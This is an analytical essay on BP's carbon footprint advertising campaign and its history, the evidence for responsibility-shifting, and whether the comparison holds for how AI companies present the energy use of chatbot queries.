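# BP's "carbon footprint" campaign as a precedent for shifting AI harm onto users

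## What did BP and Ogilvy and Mather do?

Between 2004 and 2006, the oil company BP ran advertisements inviting people to calculate their personal carbon footprint, meaning the greenhouse gas emissions attributed to what a person or household uses and buys. Its advertising agency, Ogilvy and Mather, created the advertisements and the accompanying online calculator. The campaign now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because some writers think AI companies are doing the same thing, leaving users to worry about the energy and the harm while the companies build and sell the systems. Judging that comparison requires knowing the campaign's history, and popular retellings get a fair amount of it wrong.

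### The footprint before BP

The idea of a footprint came from ecology. In the early 1990s William Rees, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, was writing a paper on how much land a population depends on when his computer crashed. The replacement had a smaller "footprint" on his desk, which gave him the term "ecological footprint", according to Mother Jones' *Why Do Oil Companies Care So Much About Your Carbon Footprint*. He introduced the term in a 1992 paper, and he and his colleague Mathis Wackernagel developed the idea into a metric. It compares what a person, a city or a country demands of nature with what the planet can regenerate, and carbon is only one item in it.

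An ecological footprint is an area of land, which is limited, whereas a carbon footprint is a weight of gas per year, with no built-in limit. Rees has complained that a figure in tonnes "doesn't mean anything" unless someone also states how much carbon dioxide the world can absorb. Interest in carbon grew after countries committed in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol to limit greenhouse gases, but mostly among specialists. Wackernagel told the journalist Victoria Clayton, in *Are You a Climate Culprit?* (2023), that people's eyes glazed over when he raised the subject at parties.

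BP did not coin the phrase "carbon footprint". In April 1999 the BBC magazine *Vegetarian Good Food* printed a piece about planting trees to erase one's "carbon 'footprint'". Martin quotes it in *Carbon footprint*, an entry in his dictionary of idioms. The inner quotation marks suggest that the magazine expected readers to find the usage new. Crediting BP or its agency with the phrase is a common mistake. A researcher interviewed by Science Norway credits BP with introducing the term, and DeSmog's *Ogilvy*, a profile of the agency, credits Ogilvy with creating the whole concept in 2004.

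BP's calculator was not the first, although NUVO's *The Truth About Carbon Footprints* calls it the world's first. An online "carbon diet" game existed in 2000. *WRI's New Global Warming Action Web Site*, published by the trade publisher BuildingGreen in June 2001, about three years before BP's calculator, described one from the World Resources Institute, a respected American research organisation. Individuals and businesses could use it to find their "carbon dioxide footprint". BuildingGreen's staff tried it and got a monthly estimate of 1 ton from energy, 2 from transport and 4 from paper.

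In its defence, BP said in a statement to the radio programme behind WBUR's *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a 'carbon footprint'* that campaign groups, governments and news organisations had popularised carbon calculators before it offered one "around 2005". Most other accounts date BP's calculator to 2004, but BP is right that others came first. BP also said that it did not popularise the idea at all, which is much harder to accept.

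### From Beyond Petroleum to the carbon footprint

The footprint advertisements were part of Beyond Petroleum, a rebranding that BP began in July 2000 under its chief executive, John Browne. BP had recently merged with Amoco and taken over ARCO, both American oil companies. Ogilvy later said it had advised BP to present itself as a new type of energy company, one that "confronts difficult issues like the conflict between energy and environmental needs". The agency ran the image campaign from the start, and the trade magazine PRWeek named it campaign of the year in 2001. Retellings in which BP hires Ogilvy in 2004 or 2005 to sell the public on carbon footprints therefore date the hiring several years too late.

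The early advertisements were about BP itself. Billboards in New York listed solar, natural gas, wind and hydrogen, and then added "And oh yes, oil". According to DeSmog, BP worried that exaggerated clean-energy claims would cause a backlash and asked the copywriters to tone them down. BP and Ogilvy and Mather settled on a modest tagline, "It's a start", which they later also used to close the footprint advertisements.

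From 2002 Ogilvy also ran a series of ads called "BP on the Street" in New York, Chicago and Washington, aimed at policymakers and influential investors. The agency's staff stopped passers-by and asked them about energy and the environment. One woman, asked to choose between her car and a cleaner environment, said it would be difficult to give up the car. The copywriters followed her answer with a line about BP's low-sulphur fuels. The series went national in 2004.

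The footprint advertisements grew out of this work. Clayton reports that Ogilvy's creative directors conceived the calculator campaign and pitched it to BP, and that BP's health, safety, security and environment department supplied the data. In one British television spot, passers-by struggled with the question "What size is your carbon footprint?" One asked, "How much carbon I produce. Is that it?" Accounts differ slightly on the dates. WBUR dates that spot to 2003, while Mother Jones dates the calculator to 2004 and the advertisements to 2005.

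BP's 2004 print advertisement, *What on earth is a carbon footprint?*, opens with the instruction "Reduce your carbon footprint. But first, find out what it is." BP tells readers that everyone has a footprint, which it defines as the carbon dioxide "emitted due to our daily activities", such as washing a load of laundry or driving a carload of children to school. It then directs them to its website to find out the size of their household's footprint, learn how to reduce it, and "see how we're reducing ours". "It's a start" comes next, followed by the slogan "beyond petroleum".

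People who retell the story usually leave out the third invitation. BP presented itself as a fellow emitter already working on the problem, and it gave the subject its own heading online, "Reducing our footprint. Here's where we stand". It mentioned the car and the school run but not its own trade, and petroleum appeared only in the slogan about going beyond it. Two years later, BP's *Your carbon footprint* (2006) replaced these examples with mowing the lawn and vacuuming, and changed "our daily activities" to "your daily activities". One pronoun is weak evidence, but the change does direct attention away from the company.

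The line "See how we're reducing ours" was also awkwardly timed. BP's emissions had been falling for several years, but in 2004 they rose by 1.7 million tonnes on a like-for-like basis, to 85.1 million, according to The Independent's *Green image dented by rise in emissions*. That total was larger than Denmark's or Norway's. According to the trade site edie, growth in the business added 2.8 million tonnes and efficiency measures removed 1.1 million.

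Online banner advertisements led people to the calculator. The blog post *Carbon calculators* (November 2005) recorded one on the magazine site Slate with the line "Small carbon footprints can make a big difference". By February 2006, BP had a web page that told visitors "It's time to go on a low-carbon diet" and linked to the calculator, as Mashable's *The carbon footprint sham* documents from an archived copy. That April, the free-market commentator Thomas Borelli, quoted in Oil Change International's *BP: Beyond Pathetic* (2006), complained that the footprint advertisements were "saturating both newspapers and TV" and countered that BP's current footprint included about 200,000 gallons of leaked crude oil.

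Two budget figures circulate for BP's Beyond Petroleum rebranding, and they measure different spending, though people often treat them as rivals. Clayton and DeSmog give $200 million as the cost of the campaign as launched in 2000, which paid for print, television and billboard advertising and for partnerships with groups such as New York's Urban Park Rangers. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, by the historians of science Supran and Oreskes (2021), gives more than $100 million a year for Beyond Petroleum advertising in the American media from 2004 to 2006. Neither figure isolates what BP spent on the footprint advertisements, so no one has documented "a $100 million carbon footprint campaign".

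Accounts of the calculator's reach usually cite BP's claim that 278,000 people used it in 2004, which DeSmog traces to a 2008 article in the trade magazine Adweek. The number may well be accurate, but nobody outside BP seems to have checked it, and a website of that period could count completed calculations more easily than separate people.

In 2007, Ogilvy won a gold Effie, one of the advertising industry's main awards, for the Beyond Petroleum rebranding as a whole, in the "Sustained Success" category. The Webby Awards, which honour websites, recognised the calculator separately that year. The entry, listed as *BP Carbon Footprint Calculator* (2007), came from Ogilvy and Mather's Chicago office and was in the Lifestyle category, alongside sites about gardening and home improvement.

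BP returned to the idea in October 2019, tweeting a link to a new calculator. "The first step to reducing your emissions is to know where you stand," the company wrote, and asked people to share a pledge. By 2020 a BP subsidiary, Launchpad, was also backing VYVE, a phone app that tracked the emissions from a user's journeys and sold carbon offsets, which are payments towards emission cuts elsewhere. When a reporter asked whether such an app let companies avoid responsibility, a BP spokesman pointed to the company's plan to cut its oil and gas production by 40 per cent within a decade.

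### How a carbon calculator works

A carbon calculator does one multiplication per activity and adds up the results:

footprint = (activity 1 × emission factor 1) + (activity 2 × emission factor 2) + …

The activity is a quantity such as gallons of petrol, kilowatt-hours of electricity or kilometres flown. The emission factor is the amount of carbon dioxide that one unit of the activity typically causes. Burning a US gallon of petrol releases about 8.89 kg of carbon dioxide, so a driver who buys 500 gallons in a year causes 500 × 8.89 = 4,445 kg, or about 4.4 tonnes. BP gave a similar figure when it opened Target Neutral, a website where motorists could pay to offset their driving. It told The Independent that an average car covering 10,000 miles a year produces about four tonnes.

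The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on the choice of emission factors. A University of Washington calculator uses 14.3 kg per gallon for a car, a life-cycle value that includes more than exhaust emissions. With that factor, the same 500 gallons come to about 7.2 tonnes, even though the driver has done nothing differently.

Catherine Bottrill (2007), in *Internet-based carbon tools for behaviour change*, showed how much such choices can change a result. Working at Oxford, she reviewed thirty calculators and, as far as each one allowed, entered the same details for a member of a three-person household with a small petrol car, some train travel and one return flight to New York. The British calculators averaged 5.79 tonnes a year. BP's gave 3.92, the lowest complete result, and the highest was 10.28.

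BP's calculator gave the lowest figure, which is perhaps suspicious, though the details are fairly mundane. Most of the spread came from flying, where some calculators roughly double the carbon dioxide to allow for other warming effects at altitude. BP's 1.12 tonnes for air travel was close to the 1.20 to 1.22 from several calculators unconnected to oil. Its home-energy figure stood out more, at 1.36 tonnes against an average of 1.82. BP asked what kind of house people lived in, whereas most others accepted the amounts of gas and electricity on a bill. Bottrill gave BP's tool 11 out of 20 for overall effectiveness, just under the average of 11.5, and liked its presentation.

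That presentation was a large part of the appeal. Toy-like animated people represented the household, and a graph moved with every answer about the home, the car, flights, recycling, and showers or baths. The blog post *Carbon Footprint* (2005) describes the process as "quick and painless" and reports a result of 12 tonnes for the family, against a national average of 19. Newspaper staff in South Africa tried it for the Mail & Guardian's *You and your carbon footprint* (2006). One, who walked to work and lived in a small flat, scored five tonnes; another, who drove a Jeep Cherokee, scored 21. A third scored ten and resolved to recycle more. A colleague with 20 tonnes objected that seven people lived in her house. Her complaint was fair, since many calculators of the time did not make clear whether the result was for a person or a household.

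### Two ways of assigning the same emissions

A carbon calculator attributes the 4.4 tonnes to the driver, who bought and burned the petrol. An accountant could just as properly attribute them to the company that extracted and sold the oil. The Climate Accountability Institute, an American research group, does this in its Carbon Majors reports, which trace emissions to the producers of coal, oil, gas and cement. By that method, Clayton writes, 108 producers account for nearly 70 per cent of global carbon emissions, with BP sixth in the world. Mother Jones puts BP's total since 1965 at more than 34 billion tonnes, as much as 7.7 billion drivers would emit in a year at 500 gallons each.

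The method also limits "ours" in BP's advertisement to emissions from the company's own operations, such as its refineries and platforms. BP reported 85.1 million tonnes of these for 2004. The figure leaves out what customers released by burning BP's fuel, so when BP invited readers to compare footprints, the petrol in the family car counted towards the family's. Mashable gives BP's output in 2005 as 4 million barrels of oil and gas a day. At roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a barrel, burning a year's worth would release about 580 million tonnes, nearly seven times what BP reported for its operations in 2004.

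Sarah West of the Stockholm Environment Institute told Clayton that individuals account for about 30 per cent of carbon emissions. This figure and the 70 per cent for the Carbon Majors come from different methods, so they don't divide the blame between individuals and companies, even though they add up to 100. Both percentages can include the driver's 4.4 tonnes, and adding them together would count those emissions twice.

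Each method also assigns people or companies emissions they only partly control. Researchers at MIT estimated the footprint of a homeless American who ate in soup kitchens and slept in shelters at 8.5 tons a year, because even that life depends on buildings, roads and services that run on fossil fuel. Switching to a low-carbon diet would not have reduced it much. The producer's total, meanwhile, includes journeys that drivers could have skipped, and if BP alone had pumped less oil, a competitor might have sold them the petrol anyway. Both totals are arithmetically correct, but holding the driver or the oil company responsible for the 4.4 tonnes also requires an argument about who could have acted differently, who knew what, and who profited.

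## Did BP mean to shift responsibility, and did it succeed?

Many critics think BP ran the footprint advertisements to make drivers, rather than oil companies, feel responsible for emissions like those 4.4 tonnes. This is called responsibility shifting, which means presenting a harm so that a product's users, rather than its maker, seem responsible for preventing it or answering for it. BP could have intended to shift responsibility and failed, or shifted it without intending to, so motive and effect need separate evidence.

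### What BP wanted

Benjamin Franta, who heads the Climate Litigation Lab at Oxford, told Clayton that the calculator was an example of "blame the consumer", a classic way of defending a harmful product. He says tobacco companies did the same, as did paint makers over lead poisoning and opioid makers when their customers became addicted. Franta accepts that people have carbon footprints and that reducing them is a good idea, but he objects that BP used this small truth to support a much larger falsehood about where most of the pollution comes from.

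Mashable compares BP's campaign to a 1971 American television advertisement. In it, someone throws a bag of rubbish from a moving car and it spills over the feet of a Native American man, played by an Italian American actor, who sheds a tear. The slogan was "People start pollution. People can stop it." Keep America Beautiful, the non-profit group that made the advertisement, was funded by drinks and packaging companies that produced the throwaway containers. BP was at least more open than those companies, because it put its own name on the footprint advertisements instead of a charity's.

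Julie Doyle, a media scholar at the University of Brighton, examined the wording of BP's campaign in a 2011 book chapter. According to Mashable, she noticed that interviewers in the British television spots asked questions such as "Do you worry about global climate change?" People naturally answered with "I" or "we", which left BP out of the conversation. In Doyle's reading, BP assigned responsibility to the individual while appearing to be already addressing the problem.

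Her analysis is good evidence of how the advertisements work on a reader, but not of what BP's managers intended when they paid for them. The parallels with other industries make deliberate blame-shifting more believable, since other companies had already done it, but they are also weak evidence of BP's intent. Unlike historians of tobacco, historians of BP's campaign so far have no internal company papers to quote.

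Geoffrey Supran, the University of Miami researcher who wrote the ExxonMobil study with Naomi Oreskes, conceded on WBUR that "we're still looking for those smoking gun documents". But he pointed to the portfolios of advertising staff who worked on the campaign, which he says show a goal of focusing attention on individual responsibility. These portfolios are the closest thing to inside evidence and deserve some weight. Still, people write portfolios to impress the next client, and an agency could have set that goal because it sincerely thought people should drive less.

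A former Ogilvy account executive on the campaign, whom Clayton does not name, remembered a different aim. BP, the executive said, wanted people to talk about how it was confronting climate change when no other oil company was. The executive also recalled that the work felt exciting. This account fits the 2004 print advertisement, which invited readers to see how BP was reducing its own footprint. But the executive was speaking nearly twenty years later and had a reason to remember the job favorably.

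John Kenney, who helped create the campaign and approached Londoners on the street for it, soured on it much sooner. In 2006 he wrote in The New York Times that "beyond petroleum" had become "mere marketing", and perhaps always had been. Mashable treats this as an admission that the campaign was a marketing scheme all along. But Kenney was accusing BP of insincerity about moving away from oil, not of shifting blame onto drivers.

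BP has not explained why it created the calculator campaign. Josh Hicks, a US media relations manager for the company, told Clayton that it had no documents or people who could explain the decision, so its motive can only be inferred. BP almost certainly wanted credit for taking climate change seriously, as that was the point of the rebranding. It may also have wanted its customers to take the blame, but either aim would have led to much the same advertisement.

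### What ExxonMobil's documents add

The record for ExxonMobil is much fuller. Supran and Oreskes compared 180 of its texts on climate change: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers that its staff wrote or co-wrote, and 76 New York Times advertisements in the style of opinion pieces. They used software to identify the words and topics that each group of texts favoured, allowing for differences in length, and then read the advertisements to see which arguments those words supported.

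The internal documents contain the phrase "fossil fuel" 144 times and the advertisements only 9 times, although the internal documents are only about twice as long in total. "Consumers" appears 21 times in the advertisements and never in the internal documents. "Energy efficiency" appears 30 times in the advertisements and once in the internal documents. In a 1982 memo, Exxon staff acknowledged the connection between the company's main business and the rise in carbon dioxide. In a 2007 advertisement, the company offered the public "simple steps to consider", such as improving their petrol mileage and checking their home's emissions with an online calculator.

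Some of this gap comes from the type of text, since technical memos discuss combustion and advertisements discuss customers whatever the company intends. ExxonMobil has also accused the researchers of cherry-picking, though they say they used every publicly available internal and peer-reviewed document on the subject. The comparison is still fairly damaging to ExxonMobil, whose staff privately traced the problem to fossil fuels while the company traced it to demand in its advertisements. But Supran and Oreskes had no such collection of documents for BP, which they discuss only in a short passage on the footprint campaign.

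They also describe how an appeal to personal choice can turn into a legal defence. Tobacco companies told the public that smokers were free to choose, then told courts that smokers who had chosen were to blame for their injuries. Oil companies have begun to argue similarly. In 2018, when Californian cities were suing five of them, including BP, for climate damages, Chevron's lawyer told the court that energy use drives emissions: "It's the way people are living their lives." The judge dismissed the case, asking whether it would be fair to blame the companies that "supplied what we demanded". An appeals court later set aside the dismissal on jurisdictional grounds. BP stood to gain from the argument, but nothing connects the argument to BP's 2004 calculator.

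### BP's reputation after the oil spill

The best-measured effect of BP's advertising is on its brand. In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico sank the Deepwater Horizon rig and released about 206 million gallons of oil. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014), a working paper published as a journal article in 2020, examined whether the Beyond Petroleum campaign softened customers' reaction to the spill.

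They first measured the reaction to the spill, using data from about 5,500 petrol stations for 2009 and 2010. They subtracted wholesale from retail prices to estimate each station's margin, then compared the change at BP stations with the change at stations in postcodes where BP had none. In the month after the spill, BP's margin fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, or about 18 per cent of a typical retail mark-up. BP's sales volumes, which they could observe only for drivers paying with a fleet card, fell by 4.2 per cent on average over the five months of the spill. Prices recovered once BP had capped the well, but volumes stayed down.

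Next they looked at whether BP lost less where it had advertised more. A simple comparison would mislead, because BP might have advertised most in places where people already liked it. The researchers therefore used the number of elections for mayor, governor and US senator in each area between 2000 and 2008 to isolate differences in BP advertising unrelated to local opinion of the company. Candidates buy up advertising space, which leaves less for companies like BP, and the law fixes election dates regardless of what people think of oil companies. The method works only if elections had no other influence on how people reacted to the spill, which seems reasonable.

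BP's prices fell significantly less in areas with more of its advertising. This effect was stronger where people bought more hybrid cars and supported environmental groups more, so the campaign seems to have worked best on the customers with the most reason to be angry. BP also lost a larger share of its outlets where it had advertised little, although Barrage and colleagues consider this result only suggestive.

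In *Beyond reproach* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, Chyn suggests that this kind of advertising convinces customers that a disaster was an accident or bad luck. That would protect the brand without shifting blame onto customers. Nobody could hold drivers responsible for a blown-out well, so the spill doesn't test whether BP had made them feel responsible for climate change. The advertising data also combine BP's corporate, fuel and environmental advertisements, and the footprint advertisements were only part of that total.

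### How far BP spread the phrase

Clayton reports that Google searches for "carbon footprint" barely registered before BP's advertisements but were at times near the top of the Google Trends scale by 2008. Oxford University Press made the phrase its UK word of the year for 2007. However, Google Trends starts only in 2004, the year of BP's calculator, so it has almost no data from before the campaign. Its scale is also relative to a search term's busiest month, so a high score in 2008 mainly shows when interest peaked.

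Other events were putting climate change back into public debate. Nerlich and Koteyko's *Carbon reduction activism in the UK* names three: Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* in the summer of 2006, the British government's Stern Review on the economics of climate change that autumn, and the 2007 report of the UN's climate panel. The paper quotes a British research council as saying that "carbon footprint" had been a buzzphrase "ever since" the Stern Review.

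But the phrase was already spreading before any of these. In *From Carbon Markets to Carbon Morality*, Koteyko, Thelwall and Nerlich used AltaVista to count the web pages containing it each year. They found 71 pages dated 2003, 170 dated 2004 and at least 1,050 dated 2005, where they hit the search engine's limit. Carbon vocabulary in general was also growing, but more slowly. Between 2004 and 2005, "carbon accounting" went from 445 pages to 675, and "carbon saving" from 89 to 234.

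The AltaVista page counts are the best evidence for BP's influence, but they have problems. AltaVista often dated a page by its last edit, so a page from 2003 could count towards 2005, and many older pages had disappeared by the time of the search. The Kyoto Protocol also came into force in February 2005, which gave people another reason to talk about carbon. BP probably helped make the phrase familiar, and Gore, Stern and the UN panel then spread it much further. No one has worked out how much each contributed.

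Spreading a phrase doesn't guarantee control over its use. Once people think of everyone as having a carbon footprint, opponents of climate policy can attack its supporters for theirs. Koteyko and colleagues record that by 2007 bloggers were calling Al Gore "Mr. Carbon Bigfoot" because of the energy his mansion used. Supran and Oreskes discuss a similar tactic, the "hypocrite's trap", which fossil fuel interests have used against climate activists.

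### Whether personal action weakens support for policy

The charge against BP is most serious if attention to footprints weakens support for structural measures. These are laws, taxes, standards or design changes that act on producers or on everyone. Personal cuts have limits. Supran pointed out on WBUR that global emissions fell by only about 7 per cent during the pandemic, when people changed their behaviour dramatically. If a calculator made its users even slightly less willing to support a carbon tax, the loss could easily outweigh the petrol they saved. The evidence comes from later experiments with similar messages, and none of those described here used BP's own advertisements.

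Two well-known studies found that focusing on smaller measures can reduce support for carbon taxes, as critics fear. In 2017 the political scientist Seth Werfel published survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear plant shut down. They were less likely than the others to support a tax increase on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among people who had done more. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported that support for a carbon tax fell when they introduced a "nudge" that would enrol households in green electricity by default. Telling people how small the nudge's impact would be helped to remove the effect. This second study bears on BP only loosely, because a default requires almost no action from the individual.

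*Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* (Goldwert, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that comes closer to a carbon calculator. The experiment divided 3,895 Americans into three groups. One saw how 21 personal actions, such as recycling or skipping a transatlantic flight, rank by the carbon they save. Another guessed each action's rank before seeing the answer, and a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Before and after, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how far they could commit to these actions and to five collective ones, such as voting for pro-climate candidates or joining a march.

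Commitment to collective action fell by 0.88 points in the control group, by 2.09 among people who saw the ranking and by 2.65 among those who guessed it first. The information therefore lowered commitment by between one and two points out of a hundred, a very small effect. Goldwert and colleagues did not tell participants how much voting or marching achieves, and they think including this might have reduced or reversed the fall. BP's calculator left out much the same information, since it covered only what a household did.

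Supran and Oreskes cite another experiment, by Palm and colleagues, in which messages about individual behaviour made people less willing to support pro-climate candidates and also less willing to change their own habits.

Other results are more encouraging. *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* reports an experiment in which people who read about someone being green on purpose rated their support for climate policies at 4.53 out of 7, against 4.22 in the control group. Stories about someone being green by accident or for status had no clear effect. In 2019 Alexander Maki and colleagues pooled 22 experiments on whether encouraging one green behaviour affects other green behaviours. They found that people intended to do more but actually did slightly less.

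I would not rely much on any one of these numbers, because most come from surveys taken in a single sitting, whereas BP advertised for years. Repetition might have strengthened the effect, or people might have stopped noticing the ads. From these results, I think a focus on personal action can weaken support for policy, usually by a little, but presenting it differently can strengthen that support.

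In 2022, Loewenstein and another behavioural scientist, Nick Chater, distinguished the "i-frame", which looks for solutions in individual behaviour, from the "s-frame", which looks for them in the rules and incentives that everyone lives under. They argued that companies that oppose regulation have good reason to promote the i-frame, and cited BP's carbon footprint as one example. They also said that some research, including their own earlier work, had put too much faith in individual solutions. Some commentators objected that the two approaches can support each other and that governments need not choose between them.

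Sarah West of the Stockholm Environment Institute similarly defended footprints, telling Clayton that calculators can motivate people to put pressure on large companies, for instance by switching to renewable energy suppliers. Britain also had a small movement of Carbon Rationing Action Groups, whose members tracked their footprints together and urged governments to adopt a "universal and equitable framework" for cutting emissions. Nerlich and Koteyko counted sixteen active groups in the UK in March 2008, with twelve more starting up. These members combined footprint tracking with political action, though they probably cared about climate policy before they joined.

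### The four features

Four features of the BP case provide a way to compare it with others:

1. The firm says something true about users' contribution to a harm.
2. It spends money or design effort to make that the thing people notice.
3. Its own choices get less scrutiny.
4. Rules on those choices come later or are weaker.

BP's advertisements show that the company made a true statement about personal emissions, since driving and heating a home do release carbon dioxide, and that it tried to get people to notice it.

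BP's advertising may have reduced scrutiny of the company, but this is an inference and the evidence is mixed. Customers punished BP less for the oil spill in areas where it had advertised more. But environmental groups were already accusing it of greenwashing in 2000, and in 2012 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the spill and agreed to pay $4 billion.

Showing that the campaign delayed or weakened rules is even harder, because it requires knowing what governments would have done without the campaign. BP also had more direct ways to influence them. Clayton describes a 2021 memorandum in which US House committee staff found that BP had lobbied extensively for its own drilling and tax interests while doing almost nothing for the Paris climate agreement it said it supported. Anyone who blames the calculator for delaying climate laws would have to separate its effect from that of the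 lobbying.

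## Does the comparison hold for AI's energy use?

Writers who compare AI companies with BP usually focus on electricity. In *The Machine Behind the Machine* (2026), Eric Stamps, an environmental communications strategist, says BP's strategy "worked brilliantly" and thinks the debate about AI is starting to go the same way. In his view, people argue about chatbot queries while the real damage comes from data centres, and users don't control where those are built, what powers them or how they are cooled. He wants clean power for data centres and compulsory emissions reporting.

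Stamps discusses data centres at length, but he doesn't name an AI company that has told users to watch their footprint. That is a serious gap, because BP itself paid for the footprint message. A blogger who recommended Mashable's article on BP also had AI in mind, but noticed that most articles about AI's energy use avoid blaming individuals.

Boris Ruf comes closer to accusing the industry of shifting responsibility, though he doesn't mention BP. In Project Syndicate's *Why Frugal AI Alone Won’t Fix AI’s Energy Problem* (March 2025), he writes that tech companies promote "frugal AI", which means encouraging customers to pick the most energy-efficient model for each task. Ruf objects that suppliers decide most of what matters, including model design and data centre efficiency, and that they publish too little information for customers to choose well. However, he gives no example of a company's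 frugal AI campaign, and the customers he has in mind are mainly businesses and academics.

Matthew Roling, who runs a climate programme at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, also puts the burden on companies and regulators. In Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), he says that eating two fewer hamburgers a year would offset his own AI use. His figure of five grams of carbon dioxide per query is probably far too high for ordinary text, and a lower figure would strengthen his case.

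### What the companies tell users

BP told people that their footprint mattered, while OpenAI and Google have told users roughly the opposite. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, which he compared to running an oven for a little over one second (quoted in Willison, 2025). That August, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini models uses 0.24 watt-hours.

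*Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) compares both figures with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. Epoch worked independently of the companies, so the companies' figures are believable for a short text exchange.

Per-query figures are much less useful for other purposes. Altman did not explain what he counted as an average query, and Mytton welcomed his figure in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* but thought a lot was missing from it. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* adds that people probably make far more requests to ChatGPT than they once made to Google, and that agents and reasoning models need more computing.

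Google's choice of a median causes a different problem. The median is the middle value when prompts are ranked by energy use, and Google preferred it because extreme values barely affect it. Joshi replies in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact* that a few extreme prompts may use much of the energy. In an invented example, if 90 of every 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other ten use 10 watt-hours each, the median is still 0.24, but the average is about 1.2, five times as high. Google described its data as skewed without saying in which direction, so outsiders cannot work out the total from the median.

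Newer estimates separate chatting from heavier work. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* (current version September 2026) measures open models on known hardware and matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. It then applies the results to typical chat sessions and to sessions with AI agents. Wickham (2026) spent nearly $6,000 on AI in six months and calculated the environmental impact per million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, in *What’s the environmental impact of my AI usage?* A figure per prompt is close to meaningless for someone who uses AI that heavily.

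Tech companies also tell the public that AI will eventually cut emissions elsewhere. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) collected the most prominent of these claims and found that 26 per cent cited published academic research and 36 per cent cited no evidence at all. Most of the claims concerned older and narrower kinds of AI, not chatbots. Like the invitation in BP's advertisement to "see how we're reducing ours", these claims present the company as part of the solution, but they don't shift responsibility onto users.

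### Altman on "please" and "thank you"

One of Altman's remarks does sound like blame when other people retell it. *The Hidden Cost of Talking to AI*, for instance, describes AI's energy use as "such a problem" that Altman has said users' politeness costs OpenAI tens of millions of dollars.

In April 2025 someone on X wondered how much OpenAI had lost in electricity costs because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a reply that was closer to a joke and did not ask anyone to stop. He wrote "tens of millions of dollars well spent" and added "you never know".

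Altman probably hadn't measured it either. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, ten million dollars buys 100 million kilowatt-hours, enough for about 290 billion messages at his own figure of 0.34 watt-hours each. That is nearly four months of ChatGPT's traffic at its July 2025 rate of about 2.5 billion prompts a day.

### A billion people sending 50 prompts a day

With Google's figure, a person who sends 50 text prompts a day uses

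0.24 watt-hours × 50 × 365 = 4,380 watt-hours

a year, or about 4.4 kilowatt-hours. Suppose the electricity comes from gas turbines beside the data centre, at the 640 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour that the Sustainable AI Group assumes by default. The year's prompts then cause about 2.8 kg. Burning 500 gallons of petrol causes nearly 1,600 times as much.

A billion people with this habit would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. The figure for 2025 is roughly 485. The billion users would account for about 0.9 per cent of that 2025 total, even though they would send twenty times as many prompts as ChatGPT received in mid-2025.

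The sum leaves out images, video, agents and the training of models, any of which could raise AI's share considerably. Much of the remaining 99 per cent isn't AI, because data centres also store files, stream films and run ordinary websites. Sam Gilbert, writing for Cambridge's Bennett School (2025), estimated that AI accounted for 14 per cent of data centres' energy use, and individuals' use of language models for perhaps 3 per cent of all AI use. Organisations' systems for recommending, targeting and analysing made up most of the rest. AI's share has very likely grown since, but as Rottenberg and colleagues explain, estimates vary widely, partly because researchers define AI differently.

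The sum also leaves out what customers do with AI. In *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (Roberts, 2026), the former Microsoft employee Holly Alpine and the economist Maksym Chepeliev discuss AI tools that help oil companies pump more oil at lower cost. A new paper estimates the resulting increase in global emissions at up to 1.8 billion tons a year. That is the top of a modelled range, and Roberts questions both the model and the accounting. Still, BP made a similar omission when it left the petrol it sold out of the figure for its own emissions.

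If the billion users sent half as many prompts, they would save less than half a per cent of data centres' electricity, and only if the companies didn't use the spare capacity for something else. A company that powers a data centre with wind instead of gas cuts the emissions from all the electricity it uses. But Rottenberg and colleagues report that Google's emissions rose by 54 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and Microsoft's by 23.4 per cent between 2020 and 2024, although both had promised to reach net zero by 2030.

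### The argument over using less

Andy Masley, a writer and former physics teacher, has made the best-known case against worrying about personal chatbot use. He writes in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad* that an average prompt causes less than 1/150,000th of an average American's daily emissions, even including a share of training, hardware and idle chips. Fifty prompts a day would come to about 0.03 per cent of those emissions.

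Masley also answers AI's critics with the lesson that many people drew from BP's campaign. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, he argues that climate campaigners had finally learned that clean energy matters far more than individual habits, and then started scolding people over chatbots, which he compares to condemning people for their bedside clocks.

Hannah Ritchie, head of research at the website Our World in Data, reached a similar conclusion in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, though she assumed a much higher figure of 3 watt-hours a prompt. At that rate, ten prompts a day come to only about 0.2 per cent of the average Briton's share of national electricity use.

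Cal Innes, who writes about AI and sustainability, accepts this arithmetic. In *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use’s environmental impact* (July 2025), he told colleagues to demand accountability from developers instead of feeling guilty. In *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use* (2026), he is more worried about how people use the small per-prompt figures. He multiplies 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day by Google's 0.24 watt-hours and gets 600 megawatt-hours a day, which over a year would supply the households of a small city. He argues that "negligible" describes one prompt, not the total when a couple of billion people each send a hundred a day.

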